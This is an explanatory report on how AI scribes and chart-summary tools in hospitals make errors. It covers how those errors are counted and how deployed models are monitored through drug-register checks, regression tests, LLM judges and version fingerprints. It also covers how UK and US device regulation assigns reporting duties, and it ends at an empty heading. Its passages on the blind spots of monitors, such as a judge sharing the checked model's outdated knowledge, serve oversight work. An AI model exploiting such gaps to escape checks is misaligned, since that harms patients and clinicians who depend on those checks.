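Ratings are easier to collect than error counts, but they measure satisfaction as well as accuracy. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians rated 75 of 208 AI summaries of real charts (36%) negatively, but their complaints included length and slow generation. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI, 2026) reports that Duke clinicians gave a tool that summarizes patients' social needs at discharge an average rating above 4.75 out of 5. Such an average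 can hide rare errors. If 1% of the notes contained a dangerous mistake and scored 1, while the rest scored 5, the average would still be 4.96.

### Error counts inside hospital record systems

Bodanki and colleagues studied a tool in Epic's record software and built an automatic detector that split each of the tool's summaries into single facts. In their preprint, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts from 671 summaries as hallucinations. An average summary had about 60 facts, 7 of them flagged, so most summaries probably contained at least one. The percentage refers to individual facts, although the title of Yesil Science's page about the preprint, *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), suggests that about one summary in eight contains a hallucination.

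The 12% rate is based on the detector's flags, which are not confirmed errors. The detector agreed with physicians on 97% of facts, but that check covered only five summaries. Even at 97% agreement, the true rate could range from about 9%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, to about 15%, if every one was a missed error.

The tool used only 5.8% of the available notes on average, so it could have left out a lot, and the 12% doesn't include omissions. Only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries had the same meaning. Even so, 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the tool with little verification.

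In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) evaluate ChatEHR, a Stanford system that lets clinicians ask a model questions about a patient's record. They estimate that each summary contains 0.73 hallucinations (statements the record doesn't support) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it). Together that is about a third of the 7 flagged facts per summary in the Epic study. The summaries may differ in length and the two methods in strictness, so these figures don't show that Stanford's system is three times as accurate.

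Doctors also make errors in discharge summaries. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, the model's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the doctors' summaries were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors. The researchers suggest some doctors may have added information missing from the earlier notes. If so, a reviewer who had only those notes would have counted a true statement as a hallucination.

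Two hospital pilots had different results. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that, across 100 admissions, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physician-written ones, although senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, so less editing was a poor sign of accuracy. *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* (TechTarget) reports that the summaries in a ten-week Stanford pilot of Gemini 2.5 Pro had low potential for harm. That pilot covered one 24-bed unit with 11 physicians (Stanford University, 2026), which is too small to provide much evidence about rare errors.

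### Real records, but no live decisions

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on the records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model checked each patient's medicines for problems and proposed solutions. A clinician judged its answers, and none of its advice affected anyone's care.

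The model flagged all 206 patients who needed a change. But its whole answer was right for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), because it often misidentified some of the problems or proposed the wrong remedy. The researchers sorted 178 failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence in incomplete information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without asking a specialist |
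| A standard rule that didn't suit the patient | 49 | Restarting several heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old |
| Misunderstanding how UK care works | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as an accidental duplicate |
| Wrong facts | 25 | Describing a heart drug as an opioid |
| Unsafe order of steps | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before arranging another |

Fabricated drug facts and outdated thresholds would both count as wrong facts, a category that made up 14% of the failures. In five instances, the model invented what a medicine contains. It described Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, as an opioid for one patient, a calcium channel blocker for another and a product containing clopidogrel for a third. For 11 patients, it applied thresholds that contradicted UK guidelines, and some of those thresholds may have come from older editions.

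Those 11 patients are 4% of the sample, but the rate among all NHS patients could be quite different because the researchers chose a third of the original 300 patients for records that already showed signs of risky prescribing. The clinician also saw the model's answers before making a judgment, which probably made agreement look better than it was. A clinician estimated that about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice without review.

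The NOHARM benchmark also uses real cases, 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. In its December 2025 version, the worst of 31 models gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases. About three quarters of all errors were omissions. The models worked alone, and a doctor might have caught some of the errors.

### Test consultations

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 AI scribes. Each vendor received recordings of the same two simulated consultations and sent back its scribe's notes, which medical professionals checked. Twelve of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine fabricated information, such as "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one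 of the two tests.

The 12 out of 20 figure counts the scribe products that named the wrong drug in at least one note. If each scribe wrote one note per recording, there were 40 notes, and between 12 and 24 of them (30% to 60%) named the wrong drug. Even that range is a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary consultations, because one unclear drug name in a recording could have caused errors in many scribes' notes.

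The scribes' true performance may also have been worse than the test showed, because vendors produced the notes offline and could have run each recording several times before choosing what to send. They did have to attest that they had not edited the notes. The province's arrangement with the vendors began in April 2025, so the scribes have probably changed since the test.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of three commercial scribes, using 142 recorded or scripted consultations. An AI model first searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to reject each important finding, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived this process in 31.3% of the notes.

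Several of these errors involved drug names. In one note, the blood pressure drug nifedipine replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps. In another, the skin moisturizer Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Access to patient records, which the scribes didn't have, might have prevented some invented names and dates. When invented names and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

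Fox and colleagues also measured how much the result depends on the checker. They compared four ways of checking the same 115 notes:

| Checker and instruction | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject any finding it defensibly could | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, with the same instruction | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% |

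The strict results probably understate how much doctors would want to fix. Two clinicians reviewed 13 findings that the strict process had rejected and judged all of them to be genuine errors. The 96.5% figure also fits with the GPs having adjusted nearly every summary.

The measured error rate depends as much on the unit counted as on the standard used. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Asgari and colleagues in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If such errors were spread at random, 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one.

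### Do errors become more common after deployment?

None of these figures shows a trend. A count from one period mixes errors present at launch with errors caused by later changes or by use of the tool. To show growth, someone would have to count errors in the same product at two or more dates, using the same standard and similar patients.

The samples would also have to be large. If researchers repeated the three-scribe audit with 142 different consultations, the share of notes with an error would have to change by about six percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 as the checker changed the share by 27 points, so comparing different studies by year cannot establish a trend.

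Fox and colleagues collected some of their notes in June 2026 and most of the rest in August. They did not regenerate the June notes in August, so comparing the two sets can't show how the scribes changed. They also couldn't get a version number from any of the three products, so they could only record the dates.

The Stanford researchers came closer to a proper comparison by using the same method to check summaries from a pilot in July 2025 and from a 10% sample of sessions between September and December, after the wider release. However, their abstract gives only one estimate of the error rate. A difference between the periods would also be hard to interpret, because the pilot had about 150 participants and the release made the system available to about 7,000 clinicians. Duke's average rating covers six months, but it doesn't show whether scores rose, fell or stayed level during that time.

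The number of errors can grow even if the error rate stays the same. A scribe that writes the wrong drug in 1% of notes makes 10 of these errors in a trial with 1,000 visits a month, and 1,000 after a rollout to 100,000 visits a month. Healthwatch England will probably receive more stories as more clinics adopt scribes, even if the scribes improve.

The error rate can also rise when different people start using a tool or when it handles more complex patients. In the NHS medication study, the model's average score was 0.83 out of 1 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

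### Do newer models make fewer errors?

Newer models generally make fewer errors, so upgrades should lower the error rate on average. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), GPT-4 wrote error-free summaries for 33% of 100 emergency visits, compared with 10% for the older GPT-3.5. Normand and colleagues cite a similar improvement on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations graded by doctors, where OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o scored 32%. These models are now old, but newer models also did better in the more recent test of updated guidance by Bergamaschi and colleagues.

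GPT-5, however, repeated planted false details more often than GPT-4o in the follow-up that Respan describes. More computation doesn't always help either. In the NHS study, gpt-oss-120b scored slightly lower with high reasoning effort than with medium effort because it raised more false alarms.

Better drafts also don't guarantee better records, because doctors may check drafts less carefully when the scribe is more reliable. If an upgrade cuts a scribe's errors from 100 to 50 a month, but the share that doctors catch falls from 70% to 40%, 30 errors a month still reach patients' notes, the same number as before.

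## How can new errors be found once a model is in use?

Hospitals can find new errors by checking a model's answers against something independent of it, such as a drug register, a current guideline, the answers of an earlier version or a clinician's judgement. Each check misses errors that another would catch, so a hospital needs several. Duke and Stanford, two American health systems, have given some of the most detailed accounts of live monitoring, but neither reports what share of its tools' errors the monitoring finds.

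### Checking drug names against a register

A register check is a program that runs on every output. It extracts each drug name, converts it to a standard form and looks it up in a drug register, usually RxNorm in the US and the NHS dictionary of medicines and devices in the UK. If it finds an entry, it checks whether the entry is current and whether the drug treats the condition mentioned in the text.

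Models extract medication names more reliably than doses. In *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini extracted medication names from patients' own accounts with an F1 score of 0.969. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are right with the share of real items that the model found, and 1 is perfect. For doses, the models scored between 0.523 and 0.751. Clinical notes probably state doses more uniformly than patients do, but a hospital's name check is still likely to work better than its dose check.

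The conversion step produces false alarms. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) lists brand names, abbreviations, variant formulations and missing synonyms among the complications, and notes that RxNorm's coverage is incomplete. An unmatched name therefore needs to be checked before it is called invented.

If a language model does the matching, it may make up the entry's code. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tests a way to reduce this error when matching names to another medical vocabulary, SNOMED CT. Software first retrieves real entries that resemble the name, and the model can choose only from those.

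RxNorm also has an approximate search that returns the entries closest to a given name, which helps with typing errors. But a program that automatically accepts the closest entry could change the invented "Zolpimistine" to the real Zolpimist and miss the error. It is safer to have a person review near matches.

The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm API* returns a status, such as "active" or "obsolete", for names that have an entry. This status describes the entry in the vocabulary and doesn't include the reason a drug is no longer current, so a hospital that wants to catch safety withdrawals also needs the regulator's list.

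An outdated copy of the register causes false alarms about new drugs. In *Missing RxNorm codes*, a thread on a forum for health-data researchers, MPhilofsky could not find the code for crisaborole ointment in a widely used copy of RxNorm, although the official service already had it. According to a reply, the code would be in the copy's next release. A model is also least likely to have learned about recent drugs, so staff who get used to dismissing these alarms may dismiss a real error.

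Checking each drug against the condition it is prescribed for can catch some confusions between real drugs. If a note says that a patient takes hydralazine for itching, the program can flag it because hydralazine treats high blood pressure. The check doesn't work when the name appears in a list of medicines without conditions. It also misses drugs that suit the disease but not the patient, such as one the patient is allergic to, and flags legitimate prescriptions for unlicensed uses.

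### Tracking guideline changes

A similar register can hold recommendations, but a hospital will probably have to build much of it. Each entry needs the text of one recommendation, its issuing body, the edition and the date. It should also list the passages in the retrieval index that state the recommendation, and the test questions that depend on it. When the guideline body publishes a new edition, someone updates the entry, replaces the old passages and tests the model on the linked questions.

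The entry for the Australian rheumatic fever rule would have changed in 2020 from a minimum of ten years of antibiotics to a minimum of five. The hospital could then have asked its tool about a few patients covered by the rule, seen "ten years" in the answers and found the error the same day. Random sampling might have needed thousands of labelled answers to detect it.

The test's expected answers should come from the same entries. Otherwise the test will keep marking the old rule as correct, as Epstein's answer key did until it was corrected.

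This method misses any recommendation that nobody has entered in the register, and keeping the register complete is a lot of work. Bergamaschi and colleagues used 140 changed topics from nine months of updates to a single reference work, or about 15 a month. A hospital could start with recommendations where outdated advice could cause serious harm, such as doses and reasons not to give a drug.

### Regression tests

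Suppose a hospital has 400 test questions with known answers. The old version of its model gets 12 wrong and the new version gets 20 wrong, so accuracy falls only from 97% to 95%. Comparing the answers question by question shows more:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 376 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 4 | 8 |

The update fixed 4 errors and introduced 12. To see whether chance could explain this, an analyst can use an exact paired test, which considers only the 16 questions where one version was right and the other wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is:

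p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + C(16,2) + C(16,3) + C(16,4)] / 2¹⁶ = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.08

C(16,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 16. The result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, so someone who looked only at the accuracy and the p-value might approve the update. But the test treats all errors as equal, and one of the 12 could be a tenfold overdose, so a clinician has to read each of them.

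Some of the 12 may be due to chance. When Epstein ran the same model twice, 8 of 284 results differed. At that rate, about 11 of 400 would differ even without an update. The hospital can ask both versions each of the 12 questions ten more times. If the new version gives the wrong dose nine times out of ten and the old version never does, the update almost certainly caused the error.

Stanford uses such tests for seven automated tasks in its ChatEHR system, including one that looks for patients who may be eligible for hospice care. Shah and colleagues report that each new task has a set of real records with clinicians' answers. Staff rerun the test on this set whenever the provider updates or retires a model, and use the results to decide whether to switch the task to another model. They also periodically extract some of the same patients' data again and compare it with the original. This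 can reveal a fault in the link to the records, which a test on stored data would miss.

A regression test covers only the questions in it, so every confirmed error should become a new question. Duke did this with Scout, a tool that answers questions about a patient's record and cites its sources. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing in May 2026 revealed a rare fault. The part of Scout that retrieves evidence could fail midway, and Scout could then, in principle, answer without any evidence. Scout checked for evidence too early to detect this failure. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer and added two regression tests, which they run before every release.

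Small tests can easily miss faults. Duke lets users save prompts for reuse. A prompt can be trialled with up to about five users if it succeeds for more than 85% of at least five patients. With five patients, all five answers must succeed, but a prompt that fails for 20% of patients on average would still pass about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these thresholds. Wider use requires more evidence, and prompts approved for the whole health system get continuing automated audits. By August 2026, only 2 of the 752 saved prompts had that approval.

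Test questions also lose value if they end up in a model's training data. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, had a model write questions and answers from the notes of 68 Stanford patients. Physicians judged 84% of the 675 questions clinically relevant and 92% of the answers consistent with the chart. The researchers removed the weaker ones and kept 508. They later generated a new set from admissions two years more recent, which required no further work by clinicians and was about as difficult as the first.

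The nine models in that study rarely invented anything. In a sample of 50 answers, the record supported 99.2% of the facts. But even the best combination of model and search method left out more than a fifth of the facts in the reference answers, so a hospital that tests only for false statements would miss omissions, the most common error.

### Reading real outputs

People still have to read some of what the model writes for real patients, because no test set includes every kind of question. They can choose outputs at random or focus on those most likely to be wrong.

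Suppose that 20% of outputs are high-risk, for example because they contain a dose for a child, and that 2% of these have a serious error, compared with 0.25% of the rest. The overall rate is then 0.6%, so a reviewer who reads 500 random outputs can expect to find 3 serious errors. A reviewer who reads 400 high-risk outputs and 100 others can expect to find about 8.

The second sample finds more errors but exaggerates how common they are, since 8 out of 500 is 1.6%. To estimate the true rate, the hospital has to multiply the rate in each group by that group's share of all outputs:

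Overall rate = 0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 0.25% = 0.6%

Risk-weighted sampling works only if someone has correctly identified the risky outputs. A new kind of error may appear where nobody expects it, so part of the sample should remain random.

Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, built a risk score that could help choose outputs for review. It predicts whether a clinician will reject an answer, using the question, the clinician's profession and department, and the model in use. Over 19 weeks at an academic medical center, its AUC was 0.719, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. Clinicians can also reject an answer for reasons other than error.

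Reading a model's outputs can reveal new kinds of error even if it produces no error rate. *MATRI* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a multilingual chatbot for maternal health. Reviewers removed greetings and duplicates, then looked for missed emergencies, unnecessary alarms, calculation errors and failed searches. They changed the procedure as they discovered new kinds of failure, so the paper doesn't use these reviews to estimate how often errors occur.

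Reviewers also need the right expertise. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary prompt at Duke before its clinical use noticed that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added up the doses incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and according to Yeh and colleagues, only people familiar with how clinicians document medicines could spot the error.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

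Many tools let clinicians rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of positive ratings is easy to track, but clinicians rate few answers. Of the 74,729 interactions that Unell and colleagues collected, 1,196 (1.6%) had a rating. Resident doctors used the tool often but seldom rated it, while nurses gave ratings much more often. If more nurses start to use such a tool, the share of positive ratings can change even if the answers do not.

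Clinicians' approval is also weak evidence of accuracy. At Stanford, clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 72.6% of the history summaries they rated. An automatic checker found two or more unsupported claims in half of a separate sample of 719 summaries. The two samples differ and the checker makes mistakes, but it seems likely that clinicians approved many summaries that contained errors. Someone who reads a summary instead of the record can't easily spot its errors.

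Incident reports are more useful because they describe a particular error. A good report includes the full input and output, the time, the model version and any retrieved documents, so that someone can reproduce the error and search for similar cases. Duke could no longer sort informal messages quickly enough as use grew, so after the retrieval fault it built a reporting form into Scout.

Reports cover only the errors that people notice. Bajaj classified 36 publicly documented AI failures from many industries and found that 53% were silent: no alarm went off, and people learned of them weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or manual review. The sample is not random, and it can't include failures that nobody ever noticed.

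### Using one model to check another

An LLM judge can check far more outputs than clinicians can. At Stanford, software splits each summary into short passages and finds the most similar passages in the patient's record. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks whether the record supports the summary. Shah and colleagues applied this method to 447 summaries from the July 2025 pilot and to the 719 from September to December. The summaries averaged 2.49 unsupported claims in the first period and 2.33 in the second. By this measure, errors did not become more common after the wider release, but the comparison is rough because the users also changed.

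When one model checks another's output, the error rate it reports depends on its own accuracy. *CuraView* (2026) used a model to check discharge summaries written by Meditron-7B and flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%). This is a screening estimate, as the paper says, because no physician had confirmed the flags.

To calibrate a judge, clinicians label a sample of outputs without seeing its verdicts. The sample must include outputs that the judge accepted, since reviewing only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not missed errors. The hospital can then correct the judge's figure:

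True error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good outputs that it accepts. Suppose the judge flags 6% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The true rate of bad outputs is 0.03 / 0.77, or 3.9%. If the specificity is 95%, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.75, or 1.3%.

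A small calibration sample can't distinguish these two cases. *Med-HEAL* (2026), for example, had medical students check 100 of a judge's decisions. If about 95 of 100 outputs are good, a judge with 97% specificity would raise about three false alarms and a judge with 95% specificity about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hundred labels are enough to check that a judge is roughly sensible, but estimating the rate of a rare error takes many more.

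Calibration also has to be specific to the task. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* found that language models reproduced clinicians' ratings of discharge summaries well overall but did worse on the section about medication changes. A hospital that relied on the overall result would put too much trust in the models' ratings of that section, where mistakes can be especially dangerous.

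The worst problem occurs when the judge shares a gap in knowledge with the model it checks. Suppose a model gives outdated advice in 1% of its answers. If the judge catches 80% of these errors, 0.2% of answers still contain outdated advice that it missed. But if the judge learned the same outdated rule, it will accept all of them. The calibration may not reveal this unless the sample includes the changed recommendation and the clinicians know about the change.

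Adding more judges may not help. According to the trade report *llm judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, a panel of models cost more and took longer than a single reasoning model, but did not agree with clinicians any better overall. Giving the judge the current guideline or the patient's record would probably help more, because it wouldn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

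Software can do part of the checking without a language model. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) describes a 2025 system that uses fixed rules for negation, dates and numbers to compare statements with the patient's record. It detects hallucinations with an F1 score of 0.856. Such a program doesn't rely on a model's outdated knowledge, but it can check only what its rules cover.

At Duke, the judge only screens outputs, and a person has to confirm a finding before anyone reports it as fact. Kellogg and colleagues recommend a similar division, with frequent automatic checks and less frequent human review of flagged cases. They also want people to recalibrate the judge periodically, to "audit the auditor". But if people read only flagged cases between calibrations, they won't see the errors the judge misses, so they should also read some cases it accepted.

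### Pooling weak signals from several tasks

A hospital may use one model for many tasks, and each task may produce too few errors to reveal a problem. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which combines the results of tasks that depend on the same ability, such as summarizing, translating or extracting data.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to write consultation notes, discharge instructions and summaries of hospital stays. In each task, the model occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely to attract attention. When the hospital combines the error reports from all three tasks, it discovers that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It then shortens the inputs for all three.

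For example, suppose three tasks each normally have 10 reported omissions a month, and one month each has 15. For a single task, chance would produce 15 or more about 8% of the time, so the hospital might reasonably ignore the increase. But chance would produce a combined total of 45 or more, rather than the usual 30, only about 0.6% of the time.

Pooling can also hide a problem that affects only one task. If omissions rise to 18 in the consultation notes and stay at 10 in each of the other two tasks, the count for the notes is a fairly clear warning, because 18 or more would occur by chance only 1.4% of the time. A combined total of 38 or more would occur by chance about 9% of the time. A hospital should look at the separate counts as well as the total.

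Capability-based monitoring is still a proposal, and Kellogg and colleagues have not tested it in a hospital. They say the list of abilities is incomplete and that it is still unclear how often to check and when to raise an alarm. A repair that helps one task may not help another. For smaller organisations, they suggest a simpler version with basic safety filters and manual review of a sample of summaries.

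### A fingerprint for a model that nobody can inspect

A hospital that can't see which version of a model it is using can ask the model the same unusual questions at intervals and check whether the answers change. Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel*, tried this with ChatGPT 5.4, whose ordinary chat window showed no version number beyond the product name.

In each of 190 trials, ChatGPT had to say which of two things was harder, in the sense of resisting scratches and dents. Ten were materials, from marshmallow to steel, and five were abstract ideas, such as kindness and death. A standard method for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each item a score so that the differences between scores match the choices:

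P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of A and B. Harada then rescaled the results so that marshmallow scored 0 and steel 100. Kindness scored 14 and death 87.

These numbers have no medical meaning, but the hospital could use them to detect changes in the model. ChatGPT answered consistently on all 64 pairs that appeared more than once. When Harada changed the framing of the questions, 3 of 36 comparisons reversed, so the hospital would have to keep its wording fixed.

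The study took place in a single session and did not compare ChatGPT before and after an update, so it doesn't show that the method detects real changes. In an earlier pilot, "life" scored as harder than "kindness", but in the main test the order reversed. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from the set-up. A clear change in the fingerprint would not show whether medical answers had become worse, and an update could change advice about one drug without affecting the fingerprint. Harada presents the panel as a trigger for proper clinical tests and suggests replacing the abstract ideas with clinical terms such as "self-harm" and "consent".

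### What to do when a check finds an error

If an error could seriously harm patients, the fastest response is usually to restrict the tool. The hospital can switch off the affected function or limit it to certain staff while someone looks for the cause. After the dose error, Duke permanently barred Scout from calculating doses and required it to copy medication information word for word. The developers first added this rule to the prompt they were testing and later to the system prompt, so that it applied to all users.

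Switching a tool off completely is harder if staff have come to depend on it. Kellogg and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose skills they no longer practise, and suggest having them regularly do important tasks without AI. A hospital also needs a plan for who will do the work while the tool is off.

When an update caused the error, the hospital can roll back to the old version if the provider still offers it. In the example with 400 questions, this would remove the 12 new errors but bring back the 4 that the update had fixed. Someone has to compare the two sets of errors, because the 4 could be more dangerous than the 12. If the 12 errors all concern one task, the hospital may be able to use the old version for that task only.

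A hospital can avoid some of these surprises by pinning a version, which means keeping the tool on one dated version of the model until the hospital chooses to change it. This gives staff time to run the regression tests on a new version before patients are exposed to it. But the software and documents around a pinned model can still change, its knowledge still goes out of date, and providers eventually retire old versions.

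Many errors can be fixed without replacing the model. Kellogg and colleagues recommend first considering changes to the prompt, the connected tools or the retrieval database. After any such change, the hospital should rerun the whole regression test, since a new instruction that corrects one answer can make another wrong.

None of these steps corrects what the model has already written. Scout logs every use of a saved prompt, including the response and its citations, so Duke can identify users whom a fault may have affected. Without such a log, a hospital that finds a wrong drug name in one patient's note has no practical way to find other notes with the same error.

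## Who has to watch deployed models, and what must they report?

Manufacturers must monitor medical devices after sale and report serious incidents to a regulator. If a product doesn't count as a medical device, its manufacturer has neither duty under device law, and most of the work falls to the hospital or practice that uses it. The same language model can count as a medical device in one product but not in another, because regulators mainly consider what the manufacturer intends the product to do.

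NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists what device manufacturers must do in Britain. They have to run a surveillance system, investigate problems, send trend reports and periodic summaries to the regulator, and report serious incidents, including events that "might have led" to death or a serious deterioration in health. Hospitals are only encouraged to report concerns to the manufacturer and to the regulator's Yellow Card scheme.

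Products that are not medical devices still have to meet some requirements in England. Under the DCB0129 standard, the supplier must assess the clinical safety of its product. Under DCB0160, the organisation that deploys it must do the same locally, with a hazard log and a monitoring plan. NHS England also wants organisations to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. But if a supplier learns that its non-device scribe has written a wrong drug name, device law does not oblige it to tell the regulator.

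### When an AI scribe is a device in Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. According to its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026), an AI scribe is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, judging by its label, instructions and advertising.

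A scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarizes a consultation, drafts letters and discharge summaries, arranges information into lists such as current medicines, or suggests clinical codes for terms that someone said aloud. In each case, a clinician reviews the output and the tool adds no recommendations of its own.

The MHRA reasons that software doesn't have a medical purpose just because it is used in a clinic. A program that displays a medical textbook isn't a diagnostic tool, even though a doctor may use the book to make a diagnosis. A summary of a meeting between specialists may help them decide on a treatment, but documenting the meeting is an administrative task. By the same logic, a scribe that documents a consultation doesn't have a medical purpose, because the doctor makes the decisions.

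A scribe becomes a device if it orders tests by itself or offers "insights" that include suggested diagnoses, even with a warning that they don't replace ordinary diagnosis. Advertising alone can also make a scribe a device. In one pair of examples, two scribes have identical functions, but only one is a device, because its manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis and improves patients' outcomes.

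The MHRA accepts that generative AI can produce hallucinations outside its intended purpose, but holds that unintended outputs do not in themselves create a new purpose. An AI scribe therefore does not become a medical device by inventing a diagnosis. Manufacturers should design their products to prevent such errors, and reconsider whether they count as medical devices with every change.

### The dispute over the guidance

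The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, objects that scribes do more than record. It calls them "inference machines" because they select what is important enough to include in a summary, which can influence care. The college also objects that similar products may face different rules because they are marketed differently, as in the two examples above. It expects more of the responsibility for errors to fall on individual clinicians and hospitals.

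The college's first argument is strongest for omissions, which a finished note doesn't reveal. The MHRA relies on clinicians' review to catch such errors, but stories Healthwatch England collected show that this sometimes fails. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related concern about "lossy compression", in which the software discards sound it treats as unimportant before transcribing the rest.

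People also disagree about how much the guidance changed. The law firm Mills & Reeve, in *AVT* (2026), calls it a clarification of existing rules. But the college points out that suppliers previously had to register their scribes as Class I devices, the lowest risk class, to join the NHS list of suppliers. According to Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, NHS England's earlier guidance treated transcription tools as devices if their summaries served a medical purpose. The regulations have not changed, but suppliers of summarizing scribes may no longer need to register them.

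Registration involved little advance checking, because manufacturers of most Class I devices declare their own compliance with the rules. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found that self-declaration leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits. The greater loss is probably the duty to monitor and report after sale, which matters most for errors nobody saw before deployment.

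Australia's regulator examined 12 scribes and found that eight had functions that made them medical devices, as Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*. None of the suppliers had registered their product as one.

In August 2026, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced an investigation into scribes in hospitals. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that adoption is accelerating although people do not fully understand the safety implications, and that ways of reporting AI incidents may not be developed enough to reveal new risks. The investigators will examine how scribes have contributed or may contribute to harm, what the risks are, and who is accountable for safety. They expect to publish a report in summer 2027.

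The British rules may change again. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the timetable: draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026, and a consultation in 2027 on which products count as devices and how to classify them. The commission also recommended more regular performance reports, and fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

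### United States

US law exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as a patient's record or a guideline, and must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

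The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its reading of these conditions in new guidance in January 2026. It previously treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. It now does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The developer of an evidence-search tool that shows doctors its sources may therefore have no federal duty to report errors. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients, although a general chatbot may still fall outside device law if its developer does not intend it for medical use.

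For AI products that are devices, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. A manufacturer can avoid repeated reviews for planned changes if the FDA approves a predetermined change control plan. *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes this as a plan that specifies certain modifications in advance, along with the methods for making them. Such a plan works for updates that the manufacturer controls, but it can hardly cover an unannounced change by the company that supplies the underlying model.

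The FDA has no general rule on how to measure an AI device's performance in real use. In September 2025 it asked the public for ideas. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association replied that current reporting tools don't adequately account for bias, hallucinations and drift. It also asked for closer monitoring of higher-risk devices. In October 2026, officials from the FDA and the MHRA were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, RAPS reports in *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

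### European Union

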